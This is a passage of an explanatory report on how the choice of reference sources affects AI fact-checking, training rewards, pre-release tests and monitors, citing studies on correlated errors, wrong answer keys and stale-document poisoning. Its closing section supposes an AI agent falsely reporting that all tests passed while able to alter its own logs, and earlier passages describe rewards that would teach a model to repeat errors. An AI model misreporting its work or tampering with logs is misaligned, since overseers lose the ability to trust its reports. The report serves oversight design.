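The dataset contains many ambiguous items, so some of those errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 judges. Human panels were worth between four and six, although Kohli simulated them by drawing ten labels per item, so their maximum was ten instead of nine.

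If five checkers misread exactly the same pages, they would be no better than one, at 86%. Real panels that share a reference probably fall between that and 94.2%. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several systems identical evidence on 300 claims. A single judge, one model reading the evidence once, was right on 186 claims. The majority of five readings by the same model, with the passages reordered each time, was right on 196. In another procedure, some model calls proposed quotations for and against a claim and another call audited them. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make this procedure's results more independent of the single judge's.

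Mixing families does reduce the correlation between errors, but the benefit can be small. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts a share *p* of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*. The share of false claims that both accept is then

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With *p* at 20%, the chance that both checkers err is 4% if their errors are independent, 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36 and 8.2% if it is 0.26. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found correlations of almost exactly 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse, at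 8.9% against 8.4%. The checkers' individual error rates varied so much that choosing an accurate second checker mattered more than choosing one from a different company.

Better models may not solve this, because their mistakes are more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third for random guessing. More accurate pairs shared wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different developers. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since two models that give the same correct answer are counted as sharing a mistake if the key is wrong. When the researchers graded the other models against one model's answers, less accurate models than the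 grader were overrated, because shared mistakes counted as correct. More accurate models were underrated.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it.

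Voting also has a limit, because a majority can't be right if every voter is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, so the best possible vote would have scored 94.8%. That is very close to the 95% limit in the example above, though these models shared no reference page. With only 17 such problems, the 5.2% estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Chen also found that a varied group of models beat repeated answers from one model when the models were similarly good individually. Variety can therefore help, but mainly when good models fail on different questions.

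### Are independent references available?

Independent references are also harder to find than one might expect from the number of websites. The Pravda network's sites republish the same material, and PolitiFact's Tuquero called Grokipedia a "Wikipedia spin-off". Sourcing can even become circular, when a newspaper repeats a claim from an encyclopedia that later cites the newspaper for it.

Database researchers have developed ways to detect such copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains the main principle that copiers repeat their sources' mistakes. Two databases that both date a treaty to 1648 may simply be right, but if both misdate it to 1684 and repeatedly share errors in other entries, one has probably copied the other or both have copied a third. Statistical models can estimate who copied whom and give less weight to the copies. *Data Fusion* (2015) reports that combining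 copy detection with estimates of each source's accuracy significantly improved the choice of true values in a case study.

This approach suits encyclopedias rewritten by language models, because a shared mistake can survive a complete change of wording. But a source that has copied only correct entries has no shared mistakes to find, and two careful editors can independently make the same common error. The survey also describes chains in which one source copies another that has already copied a third, which are harder to work out than direct copying.

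Even separate references need a rule for combining them, and a simple majority can work badly if they have large gaps. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared three rules for checking academic citations against three databases of papers:

| Flag a citation if | Bad citations caught | Genuine citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 84% | 73% |
| most databases lack it | 42% | 20% |
| all three databases lack it | 25% | 5% |

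The program matched only titles, so the differences between the rules are more informative than the exact rates. In the jury example, more references always help because each one gives a verdict on every claim, but here a missing record could mean either that the paper doesn't exist or that the database doesn't cover it.

Often the most useful independent source is the document that the reference's maintainers worked from. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) altered one figure in each of 60 passages from companies' financial filings, then asked a small language model questions about them. Its accuracy fell from 50% to zero. When it answered each question five times, its answers agreed about as often as before, so their agreement gave no warning of the errors. Checking against the altered passage caught 35% of the wrong answers, presumably because some contained other mistakes.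 Checking against the original passage caught 77%. That is an upper limit, because the researchers supplied the correct passage and a real checker would have to find it. The original can also contain errors, but not ones introduced by copying it.

### The case for a single reference

A single reference gives every checker the same standard. Developers who compare two models need to grade both against the same text, or a difference in scores may come from the references rather than the models. Users would also find it odd if one product approved a sentence about the hepatitis B vaccine and another rejected it.

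Having several references can also shift the hardest decision to the checker's developer. DiResta reports that Larry Sanger wants Wikipedia to abandon decisions by consensus and allow parallel articles with declared viewpoints, perhaps including separate "pro-life" and "pro-choice" articles on abortion. Readers could then see each side's case in full, but a checker could find support for opposite claims. Its developer would have to decide which article to use or when to call a claim contested. The developer would then be doing the work that Wikipedia's editors do now, probably with less public discussion.

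Cost is another reason. Checking guidelines for outdated advice is slow, and five independent panels would each have to do it. The same money might achieve more if one maintainer spent it all. In the worked example, five checkers sharing a reference that is right 98.6% of the time would do as well as five with independent references that are each right 95% of the time. Removing almost three-quarters of the errors would take the maintainer a lot of work, but so would building four more references without copying from the first.

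A single reference also makes it clear who is responsible for an error and where to report it. One correction then reaches every checker that reads the live version.

The same arrangement makes the reference a single point of failure, because an error in it reaches every checker and produces no disagreement that would reveal it. A second reference is therefore valuable even if it is never used to decide a verdict. Suppose both references are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, and a program reads both perfectly. On 1,000 claims, the two will disagree about 95. If people investigate those and settle them correctly, they will find about 47 of the main reference's 50 errors. If 40 of those 50 errors were copied into the second reference, they will find at most ten.

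This makes a well-maintained main reference plus an independent second one more attractive than a vote among five references. People still have to investigate disagreements, and someone has to act on the result. For example, Croatian Wikipedia's administrators kept their description of Jasenovac even though other Wikipedia editions contradicted it.

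## What the cases imply for verification in AI oversight

The damage a wrong reference does depends on whether developers use it to reward answers in training, to test a model before release, or to run filters that hold back answers or monitors that alert a person. Correcting the wrong entry fixes a filter immediately and lets testers recalculate a score, but a model trained with that entry keeps what it learned until someone retrains it.

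### Rewards during training

*FactAlign*, the 2024 project that replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money, shows how a reference's contents get into a model. Its developers had a small model write answers and split them into atomic claims. GPT-3.5 then compared each claim with passages from a copy of Wikipedia dated 20 December 2021. Training made a sentence more likely if Wikipedia supported every claim in it, and less likely otherwise. The process ran for three rounds, with the retrained model writing new answers for the second and third.

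They noted that "supported" meant supported by Wikipedia, not true in general, but the training step does not make that distinction. If the model wrote in 2024 that Rishi Sunak became Britain's prime minister in October 2022, the 2021 copy could not support the sentence, so training would make it less likely and make "Boris Johnson is Britain's prime minister" more likely. Small gaps in the reference also have a larger effect on whole sentences, because a single unsupported claim makes a sentence fail. If the reference fails to support 3% of true claims, at random, a sentence with four true claims fails 1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5% of the time.

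Later methods mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and a program scores each one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) bases its score on checking claims against retrieved documents. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares a graded reward of this kind with an all-or-nothing one that penalizes an answer for any factual inconsistency. Suppose the reference contradicts 3% of true claims, and a model writes an answer with 25 claims, all true. A graded reward based on the share of supported claims falls by 3% on average, but under an all-or-nothing reward the whole answer fails 53% of the time. An answer with five true claims fails 14% of the time, so the model would learn to write less.

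*KnowRL* (2025) computes part of its reward against an external knowledge base and another part against an answer key. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, give the scale for the second part: 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model knows the right answer to every question but the key is wrong on a share *e* of them, answering earns

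2(1 − e) − e = 2 − 3e

points on average. That is less than the 1 point for declining once *e* exceeds one third. The lung cancer questions in MedGUIDE were well past this level, since 56% of their answers no longer matched current guidelines. MedGUIDE is a test, but if a developer trained on it with this reward, a model that gave current advice would average 0.3 points. It would earn more by staying silent, and most by recommending the superseded treatments whenever the key did.

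In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured the effect of wrong answer keys in mathematics. They trained one version of a model on correct answers and another on wrong answers the model had produced earlier. The second version was 8–10% less accurate on standard tests. The drop grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

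The reward did not show this, because it was 149% higher on average with the wrong answers, which matched mistakes the model already tended to make. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. They also found errors in 372 of 600 training examples for writing database queries, and training on the uncorrected examples lowered accuracy by 5–12%. These tasks differ from recalling facts, so the percentages may not apply there. But any reference a model helped to write could reward that model's own mistakes in the same way.

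Some newer training methods give the reference more influence. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) warns that ordinary reinforcement learning can settle on a confident wrong answer, and proposes checking facts at each reasoning step as well as at the end. *EvidenceRL* (2026) rewards claims that are consistent with the supplied evidence. Both methods should reduce invention when the evidence is sound, but they also give the highest reward to the model that most faithfully repeats any errors in the evidence.

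It is unclear how much models have learned from these methods so far, whether correct or incorrect. Amatya and colleagues used five of them, including FactAlign and KnowRL, to train the same small model and found almost no improvement over the original. One method rewarded true claims that had nothing to do with the question, and another left the model giving one-word answers. The researchers ran each method only once and with less training than its inventors had used, so a large developer may see stronger effects, both good and bad.

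They also checked 300 verdicts of VeriScore, the program they used to score long answers. Where their two human annotators agreed, the program was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a developer used it as a reward, about a third of its penalties would be for claims that the evidence supported.

### Tests before release

A model's test score depends on the evidence the tester supplies. In JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark that Niwa and colleagues built, six models judged whether the evidence supported, refuted or did not settle 1,738 of the 1,913 claims. The researchers kept the list of permitted websites the same but varied how much text from those sites each model received.

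| Evidence supplied with the claim | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.444 | 0.600 |
| the passage that settles the claim | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| a long extract from the same page | 0.569 | 0.718 |
| short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.458 | 0.705 |

The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts, where 1 is perfect. The models scored almost the same when given the right passage, but their scores differed much more when they had to find it among several pages, as a checker with a search engine must. A developer who tested them only on the short passages could easily choose a poor checker.

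Telling the models the date for which the label was correct changed their scores by up to 0.063. The change was statistically significant for only three of the six models, so adding a date to a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

Using the permitted websites, annotators also couldn't settle 29% of the 1,913 claims, even though all but two of the claims had at least one permitted page to read. A checker that treats missing support as an error would have flagged all the unsettled claims.

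Amatya and colleagues did change the source, checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. The share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points, and the training methods changed places in the ranking. FactAlign's effect was much smaller, perhaps partly because it searched all of Wikipedia rather than a single article.

#### Why a model was wrong

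The reference also affects how a developer explains an error, and therefore which repair to try. *GT-FENG* (Feng, 2026) studied nine models' answers about income limits for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each state sets its own limits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly gave Oklahoma's July 2025 limit for parents as 41% of the federal poverty level. That was Iowa's current limit, but Oklahoma had also used it in the past. The error might therefore have come from confusing the two states or from Oklahoma's old rule.

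Feng first compared the wrong answers only with other states' limits for July 2025. Of 981 wrong answers, 575 (58.6%) matched one of these limits, which suggested that the models often mixed up states. Feng then added the correct state's older limits, other ways of stating them, federal thresholds and further figures from the same tables. Only 325 answers (33.1%) still matched other states' limits and nothing else. The added figures gave a quarter of the wrong answers another possible explanation but didn't change which answers were wrong.

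Part of that fall occurs because a longer list produces more matches by accident. To measure this, Feng shuffled each model's answers among the states and repeated the comparison. The share still fell by 15.1 percentage points, so only 10.3 of the 25.5 points reflect a real link between the wrong answers and the correct state's records. Four of the nine models account for most of those 10.3 points.

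A larger reference can also push the share the other way. Feng applied the method to questions about French tax law that 11 models had answered from memory. When the reference contained only the amounts in force on the test's other dates, 3.1% of the wrong answers appeared to be outdated or otherwise from the wrong period. That share rose to 32.6% when the reference covered every version of each law, then fell to 21.4% after Feng added the other amounts in the version that applied.

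A developer who saw only the first Medicaid result might train the models to rely more on the state named in the question. If old rules caused that result, giving the models current documents would probably help more. But when two rules contain the same number, a checker can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used, even with a complete reference.

### Filters and monitors in use

A filter needs a rule for when the model and the source disagree. If the source is right about 95% of the time, the model is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the first section's formula implies that the source is wrong in 72% of their disagreements. On events after the model's training, the model might be right only 60% of the time, and the source would then be wrong in only 7% of disagreements. A filter that always follows the same one will therefore do badly on one of these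 two kinds of claim.

Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a general version of this. If *π* is the share of supplied sources that are right, a fixed rule's average score is

S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

where S(1) is its score with right sources and S(0) its score with wrong ones. This is a straight line. The best score available to someone who knows *π* is a curve that never falls below any of these lines, so each fixed rule loses wherever it isn't exactly optimal.

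None of the 13 methods tested did well with both right and wrong sources on questions where one could be swapped for the other. One method, AdaCAD, gives the source more weight the more it changes the model's answer. On questions that a small Llama model answered correctly by itself, AdaCAD answered wrongly for 70% of the wrong sources, compared with 20% for ordinary reading. The size of a disagreement between the model and the source doesn't show which is right.

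Pham and Tran's system has the model write out relevant background knowledge before answering, estimates how reliable each statement is, and combines these estimates with *π*. The system answers only if the best candidate is more than 50% likely to be right. Measured by correct answers minus wrong ones, it scored 45.3 with one model and 35.0 with another, compared with 29.4 and 27.5 for the best alternatives. The advantage disappeared where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Someone also has to supply *π*, which gives maintainers a practical reason to measure and publish how often their references are wrong.

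Instructing a model to follow its source can make its answers less accurate when the source is outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where the right answer had changed. Outdated documents overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the models were told to follow the document, these figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated document. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so the instruction helps only if someone keeps the documents current.

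A monitor also shouldn't necessarily read the whole answer. When Niwa and colleagues included the original question and the full answer alongside a claim, one open model's share of "supported" verdicts rose from 54% to 93%, even though they had instructed it to judge only the claim. The four open models seemed to treat the surrounding answer as evidence. The two commercial models were much less affected.

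Looking up every claim takes many searches, so a filter could reserve them for facts that have probably changed. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to read six small models' internal activity and predict whether a fact had changed since training. It reached an AUROC of 80% to 93%, while methods based on the models' confidence or correctness did little better than guessing. In a simulation where only 20% of answers could be checked, the program found 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 45% for a confidence measure. The test covered a few kinds of fact, such as who governs a country or coaches a team, and took the right answers from Wikidata. The program also needs access to the model's internals, which outside overseers rarely have.

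### Eight requirements and their costs

An oversight system needs a reference whose faults someone can find and fix. The cases suggest eight requirements, each with a drawback that helps explain why so many references don't meet it.

The reference needs a named maintainer, so that a developer knows who is responsible for an error and notices when someone else takes over. A web address is not enough, as the change at the CDC showed. But naming individuals exposes them to pressure, as Wikipedia's editors have found, so the named maintainer should usually be an institution. The institution must be willing to accept blame for mistakes, which a group of volunteers may not be able to do.

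Each entry also needs the dates of its last and next reviews. Ahmed and colleagues' results suggest adding a third date, the day the entry stopped applying. In 50 of their cases, they showed models the same old document and changed only the date of the question, which made little difference. When they also included the date the old advice had ended, one large model switched correctly in all 50 cases and another in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less, so it would be safer for software to remove expired entries before a model reads them. Reviews take labour, and maintainers can't record an end date until they learn that the advice has changed.

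A public change log lets developers find the verdicts that relied on a corrected entry, provided they recorded which version they used. DeepFact's audit-then-score procedure depends on this kind of versioning. The log needs a copy outside the maintainer's control, because Grokipedia's log later displayed accepted suggestions as rejected. Publishing everything would spoil a private test, since models could learn the answers. A maintainer could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The fingerprints would later prove that nobody had rewritten the history, but outsiders couldn't use them to find errors.

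An alarm should go off when updates stop. If a reference changes once a week on average and the changes come at random, four weeks without a change would happen by chance only about 2% of the time (e⁻⁴), so a month is a reasonable limit. For a guideline that a panel revises every three years, a month without changes is normal, so the alarm should be tied to the review date instead. Counting edits can also mislead if only the website's design is changing. A better alarm would use weekly questions about recent, well-documented events, such as the SpaceX share sale that DiResta and Robertson used. But someone has to keep writing new questions, and the alarm won't detect a false statement in an article that is otherwise up to date.

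People who find an error need to be able to appeal to someone who didn't write the entry and who can change the reference itself. On the Croatian Wikipedia, the administrators judged complaints about themselves. At Niwa and colleagues' price of about $7.50 per claim, reviewing 1,000 disputed verdicts would cost $7,500. That is affordable for a test before release, but a large training run could produce so many more disputes that people could review only a sample. Appeals also attract organized campaigns, so the judges need rules about who may take part and what counts as evidence.

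Keeping verification separate from the model being checked prevents the loop Zhu and Kang found. The model should not write the reference, judge the appeals or supply the only evidence. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why developers are tempted to relax this separation. It avoids slow, costly searches during training by basing its reward on knowledge from the original model that a checking step had verified. Any false claim that passes that step becomes part of the standard. Full separation is also becoming harder, because models write more of the web and different models make many of the same mistakes.

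A checker needs a "contested" verdict for claims on which informed authorities disagree, such as whether every newborn should get the hepatitis B vaccine. In training, the developer must turn that verdict into a number. Deducting half a point for a contested claim teaches the model to avoid the subject, while deducting nothing lets it assert either side freely. Rewarding the model for saying who holds which view avoids both problems, but those answers take more work to check. The developer also needs a rule about whose disagreement counts.

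The last requirement is a second, independent source, mainly to expose errors in the first. Finding one that hasn't copied from the first is harder than investigating where the two disagree. Investigating the 95 disagreements in the previous section's example would cost about $710 at the Japanese price.

### Who might maintain them

Developers are the obvious candidates to maintain the references because they know where their models fail, can pay for the work and can update a reference within days. But they have a conflict of interest, since they benefit from a reference that lets their models' errors pass. SpaceXAI, for example, already owns both Grok and the encyclopedia that Grok writes. A developer could reduce this conflict by publishing the name and version of every reference behind an accuracy score, so that outsiders could repeat the test against another source.

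Specialist vendors could sell the same reference to many developers, which would spread the cost and make the reference less dependent on any one model. However, a vendor needs its customers, and the fact-checkers who relied on Meta for most of their income show how a large customer can shape what gets checked. A popular vendor's error would also reach all its customers at once.

Governments have money, legal authority and the best records of their own decisions. President Trump's executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", but the US government has not begun to define a reference truth. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House budget director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge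 uncertainty where "reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

The memo relies mainly on documentation. Vendors must supply their usage policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the rules. Agencies can ask for more, such as what the developer did to improve factual accuracy and whether the product cites its sources. They can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo names no reference for deciding whether an answer is true. It expires after two years unless the budget director extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the memo in May.

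The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the agency's draft contract terms, including the "unbiased AI principles". The final version mostly drops that phrase, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The final terms ask contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models answer factually, and require them to report within seven days any material change that makes a model less truthful. The government may also run its own automated tests for truthfulness and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend a model at any time.

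The Pentagon kept the original principles. Its memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and provides model contract language, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

An automated test for truthfulness needs a reference, and under these rules the government would choose it. If the testers used the CDC's page on autism, a model could lose points for accurately reporting what the large studies found. The rules don't require testers to use that page, and federal statistics would be a good reference on many subjects. But before signing, a contractor has good reason to ask which reference the testers will use and who will hear objections to it.

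Independent bodies would avoid some of these conflicts. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed institutions that would evaluate AI systems before and after release. Systems would be expected to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Repeating an undiscovered error from a respected guideline would probably not be negligent, but ignoring a well-publicized correction might be. This standard is fairer to developers than treating every mismatch with a reference as a fault, but evaluators would have to establish what the model could have known at the time.

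Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture such institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda. The Croatian administrators and India's attempt to set up an official fact-check unit make that a practical concern. An independent body also needs a source of income. A levy on many AI companies would make it less dependent on any one of them, but they would all still prefer lenient verdicts.

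Dividing the work may be more realistic than finding one trustworthy institution. Specialists could maintain the content, as medical panels do now. Developers could run the alarms and record which version they used, and an outside auditor could test random entries and decide appeals. This would cost more than downloading Wikipedia, and the groups could blame one another for mistakes. But nobody would both write an entry and make the final decision on whether it was wrong.

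### Proofs and logs

Some claims can be checked without consulting an encyclopedia. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and definitions by fixed rules. The proof doesn't become outdated, and editors can't overturn it by vote. People still have to maintain the program and confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

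Most automated grading in mathematics is weaker than this, since it only compares a final answer with a key. Zhu and Kang examined a dataset of supposedly wrong answers from earlier research and found that at least 16% were correct. Sometimes the key listed only one of several valid answers, and other times the grading program made the same kind of mistake as in the physics tests.

Claims about what an AI system did are harder to verify from outside. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, reports that it ran every test on a program and all of them passed. Neither Wikipedia nor a web search can confirm that. The evidence is the log of commands the agent ran, which the agent's developer normally keeps. The company whose product is under review therefore maintains the reference, and the agent itself may be able to alter files on the same computer.

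Several of the requirements still apply. The developer can store the logs where neither the agent nor the team that built it can change them, publish fingerprints of them, and let an outside auditor inspect samples. This requires storage and protection for customers' private data. Even an unaltered log contains only what it was set up to record, so an auditor who finds no trace of an action can't be sure it didn't happen.

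If an agent interacts with someone else's computer, for example by submitting a form on a website, that computer's operator may have a second record that the developer can't edit. Work that stays inside the company may leave no independent record. The GSA's seven-day rule has a similar weakness, because it depends on the contractor to notice and report that its own model has become less truthful.
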